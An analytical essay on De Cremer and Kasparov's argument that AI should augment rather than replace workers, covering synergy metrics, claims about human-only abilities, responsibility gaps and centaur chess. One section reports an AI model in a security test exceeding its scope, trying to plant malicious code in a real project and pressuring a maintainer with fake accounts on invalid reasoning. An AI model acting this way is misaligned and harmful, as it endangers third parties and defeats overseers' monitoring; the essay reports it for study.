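# David De Cremer and Garry Kasparov on AI augmenting rather than replacing humans

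## The authors and the argument of their 2021 essay

*AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It* is a short essay by the management scholar David De Cremer and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Harvard Business Review published it on 18 March 2021 for managers deciding what to do with artificial intelligence (AI). De Cremer and Kasparov argued that people and machines have different strengths, that a well-run team of both does better than raw talent or raw computing power, and that companies should therefore use AI to improve their employees' work rather than replace them. They were writing twenty months before ChatGPT's release, and the AI they had in mind was software that finds patterns in a company's data.

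De Cremer is a Belgian-born behavioural scientist with a background in behavioural economics, social psychology and neuroscience. According to the essay's author notes, he then held a chair in management at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where he had also founded a research centre on AI and people. His book *Leadership by Algorithm*, on who leads and who follows once software takes part in management, had come out the year before. In 2023 he became dean of the business school at Northeastern University in Boston. He does not work on the technology itself. In a 2024 interview with Northeastern Global News, *Business leaders should use human-centered approaches to AI adoption, Northeastern dean says*, he described his subject as the effect of AI on companies and their workforces, and said that adopting it well depends more on changing behaviour than on engineering. Nearly all the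 practical advice in the essay is likewise about the psychology of teams.

Kasparov became world chess champion in 1985 at 22, the youngest up to then, and kept the top rating in the world for twenty years. He won a match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. According to De Cremer, Kasparov likes to joke that he was the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a computer. A week after the essay appeared, Kasparov told a webinar that he had first seen the defeat as a curse but now saw it as a blessing, because it got him interested in how people and machines interact (NUS News, 2021, *Chess Grandmaster Garry Kasparov*). His book on the subject, *Deep Thinking*, came out in 2017.

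De Cremer and Kasparov got talking at a conference where both were speakers. It was presumably online, since the D'Amore-McKim School of Business, De Cremer's school at Northeastern, describes a June 2024 event as their first meeting in person. By then they had written three pieces together, all in 2021. They followed the March essay with two short papers in the journal *AI and Ethics*. *The ethical AI—paradox*, published on 24 June, argues that people, not algorithms, must answer for what AI does. *The ethics of technology innovation* appeared on 27 September.

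### The argument, premise by premise

De Cremer and Kasparov write briskly and do not number their steps. Set out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. People who expect AI to replace workers assume that AI and people have the same abilities.
2. They do not have the same abilities. AI is fast, accurate and consistent, while people have intuition, emotion and a feel for culture.
3. AI therefore suits closed systems, and people suit open ones.
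4. Chess shows that a good way of combining people and machines beats raw strength.
5. So companies should build mixed teams of people and machines, with people leading them.

De Cremer and Kasparov start from a forecast that AI will add as much as $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, and from the widespread belief that companies will begin to replace employees with machines. They write that machines are already displacing people in manufacturing, service delivery, recruitment and finance, and that these people end up in worse-paid jobs or in none. But they reject the inference that humans and machines are now competing for work in a contest only one side can win.

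De Cremer and Kasparov distinguish three kinds of intelligence. Artificial intelligence (AI1) imitates human behaviour, finds patterns in data and does not tire. Authentic intelligence (AI2) consists of the human abilities to imagine, anticipate, feel and judge. They argue that these abilities are unique to people and do not need a steady supply of external data. Augmented intelligence (AI3) combines the two to serve people. De Cremer calls this scheme "Triple AI".

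De Cremer and Kasparov assign each of the first two kinds to a different type of system. In a closed system, such as an assembly line, the rules are clear and nothing from outside disturbs the work. In an open system, the organisation has to deal with its surroundings, which means sudden changes, distorted information and the need for a long-term strategy. Their illustration of a closed system is odd for an essay against replacement, because it describes a machine doing a human supervisor's job. They write that Amazon used algorithms as managers on the assembly line, to supervise workers and even fire them, and that AI can do this more accurately than human supervisors. Taken literally, then, the third premise implies that machines will take over some existing work entirely. How reassuring the essay is depends on how much work that is, which De Cremer and Kasparov do not estimate.

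The evidence for the benefits of combining human and artificial intelligence comes from chess, mainly from a 2005 online tournament. Two amateurs with three computers won it against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process beats both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He later called this Kasparov's Law.

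The essay's use of chess poses a difficulty for its argument, whatever the chess results show. Chess has fixed rules, and no outside event changes the position on the board, so by the essay's own definition it is a closed system, the kind of setting in which AI is supposed to do best. At the 2024 event, according to the D'Amore-McKim School of Business, De Cremer contrasted business with "closed systems like chess", and Kasparov said that machines would dominate wherever the rules are fixed. If a good process let people add something even in chess, it may well let them add more in business, where judgment counts for more, but this is an argument by analogy that the tournament cannot establish.

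De Cremer and Kasparov make three recommendations. First, leaders should expect employees to distrust a machine on the team much as they distrust any outsider, sharing less information and avoiding working with it. Leaders should be trained to deal with this. Second, companies should train leaders to coordinate and coach mixed teams, the skill the amateurs used to win in 2005. Third, a person who understands how AI works and what it is good for must stay in charge of the process and decide how to use it in people's interest.

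The worry about distrust leaves out the opposite problem, that people can rely on AI too much. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe people who ignore good advice from an AI and others who follow its suggestions without looking any further. A leader who has learned only to overcome distrust of AI could make over-reliance more common. The recommendations also don't tell a manager how to recognise a task that the AI, or the person, would do better alone.

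De Cremer and Kasparov give two kinds of reasons for the "should" in their title. The first is that mixed teams will be more efficient, accurate and creative. The second concerns the purpose of work. They complain that cost-cutting has led businesses to present the machine as a new super-employee, with people in an inferior role serving it, and they want the workforce of the future to improve human well-being as well as output. These reasons can conflict. If a company got better results without its staff, the performance argument would favour letting them go, and only the well-being argument would count against it. Both kinds of reasons came up in the webinar. Kasparov said it would be fine for people to contribute 2 per cent and machines 96 per cent if together they reached 98. De Cremer agreed, and called the 2 per cent the most important part because it makes the work meaningful.

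### Augmentation, synergy and replacement

"Augment" can mean two things, and much of the later evidence turns on which. A person may do better with AI than without it; that is augmentation. Or the person and the AI together may do better than the better of the two alone; that is synergy, and it is harder to get. Vaccaro and colleagues draw the distinction in their review. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of research on chess, write it as two differences. With P for performance on some measure, H for the human and A for the AI:

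augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

In an invented example, a claims handler working alone scores 60 on an accuracy test, the AI alone scores 80, and the handler using the AI scores 72. Augmentation is 72 − 60 = +12, and synergy is 72 − 80 = −8. The handler is much more accurate with the AI, but the company would get more accurate decisions from the AI alone.

Real experiments have produced both the same pattern and its opposite. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one study in which people sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones and, in a separate task, classified pictures of birds. The design and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks.

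| Case | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 | 80 | 72 | +12 | −8 |
| Fake hotel reviews (% correct) | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures (% correct) | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

AI assistance improved people's performance more on the hotel reviews, but people and AI together outperformed either one alone only on the bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it.

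Augmentation minus synergy equals max{P(H), P(A)} − P(H), which is the AI's lead over the person, or zero if it has no lead. In the invented case, that is 12 − (−8) = 20 points. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions as AI improves. If a new version of the software scores 90 alone and lifts the handler to 78, augmentation rises from 12 to 18 while synergy falls from −8 to −12. A company that tracked only how much AI helps its staff would see steady progress while the performance case for having the staff weakened.

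Replacement means that an AI does the work a person did before, without that person. Performance scores are relevant to whether a company should replace someone, but they do not settle it. If synergy is negative, the company would get better performance by dropping the weaker partner. If it is positive, dropping either one would lower performance, though a person's salary may still exceed the value of the extra performance. A company may also keep people on despite negative synergy, because the law requires it or because rare mistakes would be very expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues regard augmentation as the right measure in such cases, where full automation is not an option. Otherwise, they observe, most people who promote human-AI teams tacitly assume synergy. On average, experiments have not shown it, either in their 2024 review or in the newer studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone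 (2026) analysed in *AutoAnalysis*. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* included a score for the AI alone, which is needed to test for synergy.

### What each premise needs

The opening premise, that fear of replacement rests on assuming that AI and people have equal abilities, concerns only replacement and is too strong. A machine can take over a job without having the worker's abilities, as long as it produces something the employer will accept instead. The essay itself mentions weaving as an early example of work that people handed to machines, and a power loom has only the one weaver's ability that mattered to the mill owner. A weaker version of the premise is defensible: AI is unlikely to replace people in jobs that require something AI cannot supply in any form.

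The difference in abilities between people and AI matters mainly because synergy requires it, but it is far from sufficient. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, people must also be better at some parts of the task and the AI at others, and the team must give each part to whichever does it better. Meeting that last requirement takes a good process. This is the essay's most interesting point, because a company can change its process far more easily than it can change what people or machines are good at.

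The distinction between closed and open systems does not depend on augmentation or synergy. It compares a person working alone, P(H), with an AI working alone, P(A), and the AI does better in closed systems while the person does better in open ones. From that alone, one could just as well conclude that companies should have no mixed teams and should split the work, with machines on the assembly line and people in the boardroom.

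The claim of synergy therefore has to rest on chess, and only the first of the two comparisons in Kasparov's Law can support it. That comparison, in which a weak player with a machine beat a strong computer alone, is a claim of synergy provided that the computer was at least as good as the ones the team used. The second, in which the same team beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process, is a good reason to care about process, but it leaves open whether either team did better than its own computer would have done alone.

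The support the conclusion needs depends on how one reads "should". If companies should build mixed teams because such teams perform best, there must be synergy in the open systems where the essay places human strengths. If they should do so because work ought to serve the people who do it, augmentation is enough, provided one also judges that keeping people in the work is worth any resulting loss in performance. De Cremer and Kasparov want the first reading as well as the second. They introduce augmented intelligence by asking what it can offer that artificial and authentic intelligence cannot, which is a question about synergy, although the title mentions only augmenting.

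## Abilities said to be human only: intuition, judgment and responsibility

A person and an AI together can outperform the AI alone only if the person contributes something the AI lacks. De Cremer and Kasparov say that people contribute intuition, imagination and judgment. They could mean that AI lacked these abilities when they wrote in 2021, that AI can never have them, or that people will keep a relative advantage in using them even once AI is better at everything. Evidence against one of these claims is not necessarily evidence against the others.

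### What "unique to humans" could mean

The claim is mostly fair as a description of business software in 2021, which couldn't be trusted to judge, for example, whether a supplier was bluffing. But the limits of software in 2021 are a weak basis for advice about the future of work, especially advice to retrain leaders and rebuild teams, which takes years.

De Cremer and Kasparov seem to mean something more lasting, since they call the abilities "unique to humans" and attribute the difference to AI's dependence on data. They went further in June 2021, writing in *The ethical AI—paradox* that AI does not "say or demonstrate anything new" beyond the data it learns from.

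A proof from November 2026 is hard to reconcile with that. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

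Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge guided the approach. He wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he steered the work to the right analogous situation. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example involves the theta lift, a construction that the proof applies many times in a chain. For a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to some number X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge thought this line alone was enough to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

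If a graduate student had made the suggestion, a supervisor would have called it intuition or imagination. Claude had learned its mathematics from people, as Alpöge had, but the proof was not in anyone's data because nobody had found it. Confident statements about what AI cannot do also have a poor record here. According to Mowshowitz, forecasts on the site Metaculus put a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and around 2035 just before the announcement.

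De Cremer and Kasparov bring in these abilities because they "make us effective", and a colleague who makes good suggestions is effective whatever it felt like to have them. One could still argue that real intuition must be felt, and the proof is not evidence either way on whether Claude feels anything. Feeling matters in its own right when the customer is paying for it. A patient who has just had bad news may want a nurse who is actually sorry, and better wording from an AI would not satisfy that wish. This would be a good argument for keeping people in some jobs, but it depends on what patients want rather than what AI can do, and the essay does not make it.

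The remaining possibility is a relative advantage. Economists say that someone who is worse at everything still has a comparative advantage in the tasks where they are least far behind. Suppose an AI can check 100 contracts or handle 20 client calls in an hour, while a person can check 5 contracts or handle 4 calls. The AI is twenty times as fast at contracts but only five times as fast at calls. If the person spends an hour on calls instead of contracts, the firm loses 5 checked contracts, but the AI has 4 fewer calls to handle. That frees twelve minutes, in which the AI can check 20 contracts. The firm ends up with 15 more contracts checked and the same number of calls handled.

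Comparative advantage protects wages only while AI time is scarce or expensive. In the same example, the person takes an hour to make calls that the AI could make in twelve minutes. If the firm can rent as much AI as it likes at $10 an hour, it has no reason to pay the person more than $2 an hour, and if the minimum wage is higher than that, the job disappears. Comparative advantage also has no special connection with intuition, since people might lag least at carrying boxes. It doesn't produce the better teams that De Cremer and Kasparov promise either, because the extra output comes only from adding a worker, and adding a second copy of the AI would increase output more.

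### Closed systems and checkable work

Mathematics is about as closed as a system can be under De Cremer and Kasparov's definition, because no outside event can make a valid proof invalid. The Riemann proof therefore fits their claim that AI suits closed systems. However, they expected AI to do "lower-level routine tasks" in such systems, and solving the most famous open problem in mathematics was not a routine task.

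A better guide to what AI did well by late 2026 is whether anyone can check the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are much less inclined to expect AI to succeed at everything, but they make a similar distinction, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. To test this, they had leading AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

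The essay's distinction does not explain that result very well. A researcher can write a paper without having to cope with sudden changes or distorted information. The agents presumably lacked some equivalent of Lean to check whether their work was any good. Conversely, an airline pricing its seats runs an open system, because it has to deal with storms, strikes and rivals' sales, but it finds out every day how much it has earned. Airlines have left much of this pricing to software for decades.

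Software development includes some work that can be checked automatically and some that can't. The Riemann proof was an enormous piece of software. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 files, all of which compiled when he ran his own check. Agents are also taking on more ordinary work, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) observes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision. An agent can test a program as often as it needs to, but passing the tests only establishes that the program does what they check for. A compiler can't check whether customers will still want the program in a year, which is the sort of thing De Cremer and Kasparov had in mind when they wrote about anticipation.

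Even with the Riemann proof, where Lean can confirm that the code is valid, only a reader can say whether the explanation makes sense. By 22 November Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, had drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, though it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

So human judgment still mattered a good deal in late 2026, roughly where the essay said it did, since a long-term strategy is exposed to outside events and hard to check. But this describes present systems. Kapoor and colleagues write that agents cannot do such research "yet", and they plan to repeat their tests on better models. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so a company that designs its teams around AI's current limits should expect to redesign them.

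### "The ethical AI—paradox"

In *The ethical AI—paradox*, a four-page opinion paper, De Cremer and Kasparov argue that a person should be in charge even if AI one day judges as well as people do, because somebody has to answer for what happens. The paradox is that better technology calls for more human responsibility rather than less.

De Cremer and Kasparov reject the belief that ethics is a technical problem a company can solve by buying the right software. They trace this belief to the habit of attributing human qualities to machines. They argue that an AI has no intentions of its own, so it cannot decide to do good or bad. It can do harm, but that depends entirely on what its users intend. In their view, complaining about a biased algorithm is like complaining about one's reflection, because people build AI and it reflects their biases.

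De Cremer and Kasparov add a distinction from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. In their account of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a computer can decide on an action that someone has programmed, but it cannot choose, because choosing takes judgment and only people have that. The distinction adds little to their argument. If judgment is human by definition, machines never choose, but no observation of a machine could count for or against that. If judgment is a testable ability, the claim that only people have it has to be tested against the same kind of evidence as the claim about intuition.

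Their main example is the algorithm that set grades for A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, in 2020, after the pandemic led the government to cancel them. It predicted pupils' results from their schools' past results and marked many pupils down, particularly at poorer schools. De Cremer and Kasparov write that the algorithm was meant to reduce teachers' bias but amplified it instead. Their own description makes this explanation doubtful. An algorithm that works from a school's record will mark down a brilliant pupil at a weak school even if every teacher there is fair. The fault lay in judging individuals by their school's history. People chose that method, which supports De Cremer and Kasparov's view of who was responsible, but it is wrong to compare the algorithm to a mirror, because the method created an unfairness that may not have been in anyone's marking.

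Their other example is a drone that, according to a report to the UN Security Council, attacked people without a specific order. They argue that blaming the drone is like saying a gun fired itself after a person pulled the trigger, since people had programmed the drone to attack and loaded the coordinates. In Weizenbaum's terms, the drone decided and the people chose. De Cremer and Kasparov treat the attack as established, but their only source for it is a story in the Independent with "may have attacked" in its headline, and they give no separate source for the coordinates. The comparison depends heavily on the coordinates, because loading them is much like aiming a gun. A person who sends out a drone to find its own targets hasn't aimed it, so the case for holding that person responsible has to rest on something else.

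De Cremer and Kasparov also deny that people could build a machine more ethical than themselves "in the same way a programmer can create a chess program" that plays far better than the programmer. But if everything people build mirrored their flaws, no chess program would play better than its author. The difference is probably that a chess game has a result, so a program can play millions of games and keep what wins, whereas there is no agreed score for ethics as a whole. Some parts of ethics can be scored. For example, an exam board can count how many pupils an algorithm marks down at rich and at poor schools, and then change the algorithm. De Cremer and Kasparov partly concede this when they recommend AI as a tool for finding biases that people have not noticed in themselves.

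### Acts that nobody intended

The idea that every harmful act by an AI goes back to someone's intention meets an objection that the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised in 2004. As *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) recounts it, people normally trace a machine's failure back to its designers, owners or operators, because they control how it works. With a machine that learns from experience, this becomes much harder to justify, since the machine may do things that nobody programmed. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) gives the argument in two premises and a conclusion, which come to this:

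1. AI systems that go on learning by themselves are very hard, and sometimes impossible, for people to control and predict.
2. A person is morally responsible for what an AI does if and only if people can sufficiently control and predict it.
3. So when an AI is beyond sufficient control or prediction, no person is responsible for what it does.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) quotes another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, whose example is close to the drone case. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error. The aircraft acts on reasons its software formed by learning from experience. A commander sent it out, but nobody aimed it at these men, so the comparison with a fired gun does not help.

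A real case occurred in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well AI models could break into computer systems. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI reports that in the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

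Nobody had asked the model to do this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why it happened. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. De Cremer and Kasparov argue that whether an AI does harm depends only on human intentions, but here the model acted against the intentions of the people running it.

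Even so, it is easy to find people who can answer for what happened. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI accepted in its August report that its design choices had, to some degree, "enabled the behaviour". AISI now writes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". An institution can fail in that duty without having intended or foreseen any particular act.

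The argument for a gap therefore sets too strict a condition when it makes responsibility depend on predicting and controlling what the AI does. Someone who lets a large dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if they did not want that and could not have known which child it would bite, because they should have known that something like it could happen. A commander can likewise be responsible for deploying a weapon whose targets nobody can predict, and a company for giving an agent access it did not need. The model's autonomy does not settle whether AISI was negligent, which depends on what its testers should have expected by July 2026.

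Negligence will not cover every case. A hospital might carefully test a diagnostic system, monitor it, and still see it fail in a way nobody could have guarded against. There may be no one to blame, and *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* describes the worry that victims would then have no moral right to compensation. But the law can make whoever deploys a system pay for the damage regardless of fault, as it often does with defective products.

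De Cremer and Kasparov don't separate the claim that an AI is not morally responsible for what it does from the claim that human choices fully explain what it does. The first can be true without the second. Nobody holds a dog morally responsible for what it does, but nobody thinks its owner's choices explain everything it does either. The first claim is also disputed. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) cites Christian List's view that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. But De Cremer and Kasparov can defend the first claim without the comparisons to a mirror and a gun, and they sensibly limit it to AI "in its current capacity".

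Kasparov has also appealed to free will, telling Verdict, "We have free will, our machines do not". A company that uses algorithms to fire people, as the March essay describes Amazon doing, needs to decide who is responsible for a dismissal, and it can do so without settling whether machines have free will.

*The ethical AI—paradox* proposes training as the remedy. Governments are urging everyone to learn digital skills, and De Cremer and Kasparov fear that an "almost obsessive focus" on these will cause people's social skills to decline. They want decision-makers to have more training in ethics, including what psychologists know about when people are most likely to behave badly. They also want technical work to make data analysis more transparent. This is good advice for a case like the A-levels, where someone could have asked in advance what the method would do to a strong pupil at a weak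 school. But De Cremer and Kasparov offer no evidence that the training works, and the one source they cite for it is a review of workplace ethics that De Cremer co-wrote.

Training of this kind helps least when an AI does something nobody chose. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models' invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, so a conscientious supervisor who reads a model's stated reasons may be wrongly reassured. She would also need to know how the model behaves in tests and have the authority to limit what it can access.

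## Human and computer teams in chess

De Cremer and Kasparov's essay takes its only evidence that a person can improve a machine's performance from chess. Chess is a good test because every game has a result and strong engines can check every move. But their examples date from 1998 and 2005, and engines have improved greatly since.

### Deep Blue and León

Kasparov lost a game to the computer Deep Blue in February 1996, in a match he won 4–2. In 1997 he lost a six-game match to it by 3½ to 2½. De Cremer and Kasparov get this slightly wrong when they write that Kasparov became the first human to lose a high-level game to a machine in 1997.

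The correction matters mainly because it shows how gradually engines overtook people. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for the New York Review of Books, Kasparov (2010) recalls beating 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and drawing matches with two commercial programs as late as 2003. In his view, contests between people and machines were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because computers were too weak before then and too strong afterwards. He introduced advanced chess in the middle of this period, when the best human players and engines were close in strength and could still correct each other.

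In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played six games against each other, each using a PC for help. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov explained in 2010 that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, while freeing both players to think about strategy. He also admitted that the games were far from perfect because the players had little time to consult their computers.

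De Cremer and Kasparov add in their 2021 essay that the PC cancelled out Kasparov's strategic advantage too. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the engine calculates and the person plans, because the better planner should then still have won. Perhaps Kasparov's lead over Topalov had been mostly in calculation, or six games were too few to show his lead in strategy. Because both players had engines, the match could not show whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone.

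### The 2005 tournament and the process claim

The 2005 tournament on the website Playchess.com was a freestyle event, open to any mix of people and computers, and the entrants included engines playing alone. First prize was $10,000. The winning team, ZackS, remained anonymous until the end. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), its members were two Americans, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398.

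These are ordinary club players' ratings. Chess ratings mostly follow a system devised by Arpad Elo, in which a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. Grandmasters are typically rated at least 2500. Without a computer, Cramton could expect to score about one point in 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

Kasparov attributes the amateurs' victory to their skill in "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. Without an operator's input, an engine divides its time among many possible moves. An operator can concentrate the search on one promising sequence by entering it and having the engine analyse the position at the end. According to *Freestyle Chess Tournament*, a post on the forum Red Hot Pawn, Cramton and Stephen ran four engines on their three computers. Running several engines also lets an operator see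 where their results differ and search further there. These methods require knowledge of engines more than of chess. In Stephen and Cramton's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen lists a master's degree in statistics and a job in databases.

The process claim comes from Kasparov's 2010 essay, where it described what had happened at one tournament. In 2021, De Cremer and Kasparov repeated it word for word as a lesson for managers.

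The tournament gives reasonable support to the claim that a person can improve on a strong computer. Two entries ran the chess supercomputer Hydra, on 16 and 32 processors with specially built hardware, and both were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). One unaided engine reached the quarter-finals, but a grandmaster with a lesser machine then "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. De Cremer and Kasparov leave out these results, though they bear more directly on synergy than the amateurs' victory does. The results are mostly for strong players, since six of the eight quarter-finalists were teams of titled players with computers.

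The evidence that process made the difference is weaker. Nobody measured the teams' processes. Kasparov inferred that the amateurs had a better process because they won with less chess knowledge and less computing power, but luck could also explain much of a single victory. A proper test would have the same people and engines work together in different ways and compare the results.

ZackS had a chance to win the second freestyle tournament too, but a team using Hydra won. In the last round ZackS, running the engine Shredder, lost to a centaur. ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* described the game as a duel between the centaur and "the pure power of the machine", so Stephen seems to have been leaving more to the engine by then. It is only one game, but the result is consistent with Kasparov's view that how the amateurs used their engines mattered.

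### Centaurs against engines alone, 2005–2008

The organisers held eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and centaurs generally did better than unaided engines. Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster who covered several of the tournaments, reported that in June 2006 three copies of the engine Rybka, playing without human help, reached the tie-breaks for places in the final but none qualified.

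A year later the contest was closer. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that Rybka, running alone on 32 processors, came first in the qualifying event, ahead of all the centaurs. But it finished sixth in the ten-player final, which Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, won with his wife Iweta, an International Master (Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Preparation may explain the difference, since centaurs had a larger advantage in all-play-all events, where they knew their opponents in advance and could choose openings to suit, than in open events with pairings at short notice.

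Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) covers 850 performances from the eight tournaments and 849 by computers playing elsewhere in the same years. Regan analysed every position with Stockfish 4, an engine that did not exist when the games were played. An earlier study of his had used a version of Rybka, but many freestyle teams had also used Rybka, which could have biased the results in their favour.

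If freestyle teams had been no better than computers, they should have taken about 50 of the top 100 places. They took 85 in the ranking by how often the moves played matched Stockfish's top move. But they took just under half in the ranking by average error, which is how much lower Stockfish scored the moves played than its own top move.

The two measures can disagree because average error also depends on how bad the non-matching moves are. Suppose a centaur matches the engine on 70 moves in 100 and loses 0.20 of a pawn on each of the other 30. Its average error is 0.06. A computer that matches on only 60 moves but loses 0.12 on each of the other 40 has a lower average error, 0.048. Teams that consult several engines will tend to find the move most engines would choose, so the matching measure may overstate how well they play.

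The comparison also has two flaws. Regan included all the freestyle entrants, some of which were engines playing alone. The computers with the lowest average errors had more thinking time in their matches than the freestyle teams had, which may have hidden a real advantage for the centaurs. For 2005–2008, tournament victories are therefore better evidence of synergy than move quality is.

### What the human players contributed

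Cramton and Stephen were much worse at chess than the grandmasters they beat. If their coordination won the tournament, companies might benefit from looking for people who work well with AI, even if they are not the best in their field.

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this with many more players. They identified 112 people who had played in centaur or engine tournaments and collected their results from 2000 to 2017, including those from ordinary games. In what they call engine chess, the engine plays by itself after a person has chosen it, adjusted its settings and prepared its databases.

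In conventional games, a rating one standard deviation higher, or about 183 Elo points, raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, it had almost no effect. The strength of a player's engine made no detectable difference either, which Krakowski and colleagues attribute to anyone being able to get a top engine free or cheaply. Skill at playing with engines, which they estimated from a player's earlier results in such tournaments, did matter. An increase of one standard deviation in this skill raised the chance of winning a centaur game by about 7.6 percentage points. They found no relation between this skill and ordinary chess ability.

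Krakowski and colleagues recognise that using past centaur results to predict later ones is a little circular. They therefore also measured how many different engines each player had used, and found that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games.

However, the study compares centaurs with other centaurs, so it cannot show that any of them played better than an engine alone. Suppose one player's interventions make the engine slightly worse and another's make it much worse. The first player will win more games and look more skilled, although both would do better to leave the engine alone. The 7.6 points are therefore evidence that people differ in how well they work with engines, which is a good reason for a company to choose and train them carefully if it uses mixed teams at all.

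Training may be hard to design, though. Krakowski and colleagues searched player forums and tournament reports and found no explanation of exactly how people add value in engine chess. They suspect that players keep their settings secret. Even in chess, where researchers can examine every move, they know little about what makes up the coordinating skill that De Cremer and Kasparov want leaders to learn.

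Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, isolated one part of it, deciding whom to trust in a given position. They built teams from two programs. Maia, which learned from human games, stood in for a person rated about 1900, and Leela had learned only by playing itself. When the two suggested different moves, a manager chose between them. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried several managers in 1,000 games each against Stockfish, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. These are the scores when Maia and Leela were about equally strong:

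| Player or team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine, at its best | 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on the outcomes of games | 0.54 |
| Team with a manager that could simulate how each choice would turn out | 0.80 |

The trained manager did not see the suggested moves. It had learned from results which partner tended to do better in which kinds of position, and it managed the team better than the chess expert did. The expert mistakenly judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but a brilliant move is of little use if the weaker partner cannot follow it up. This is good evidence that coordinating a team is a different skill from playing well.

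The expert's team outperformed both Maia and Leela, but counting that as synergy leaves out how well the expert would play alone. The strongest version of the expert would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves. A company with an expert that good would do better to let it do the work than to have it choose between two weaker colleagues.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela and the opposing engine stronger while leaving Maia as it was. Both the trained manager and the expert still produced synergy when the gap between the partners was moderate, but neither did when it was larger. The manager that could simulate outcomes still produced a substantial benefit in those teams, so the weaker partner occasionally had the better move, but it was too hard for a realistic manager to tell when.

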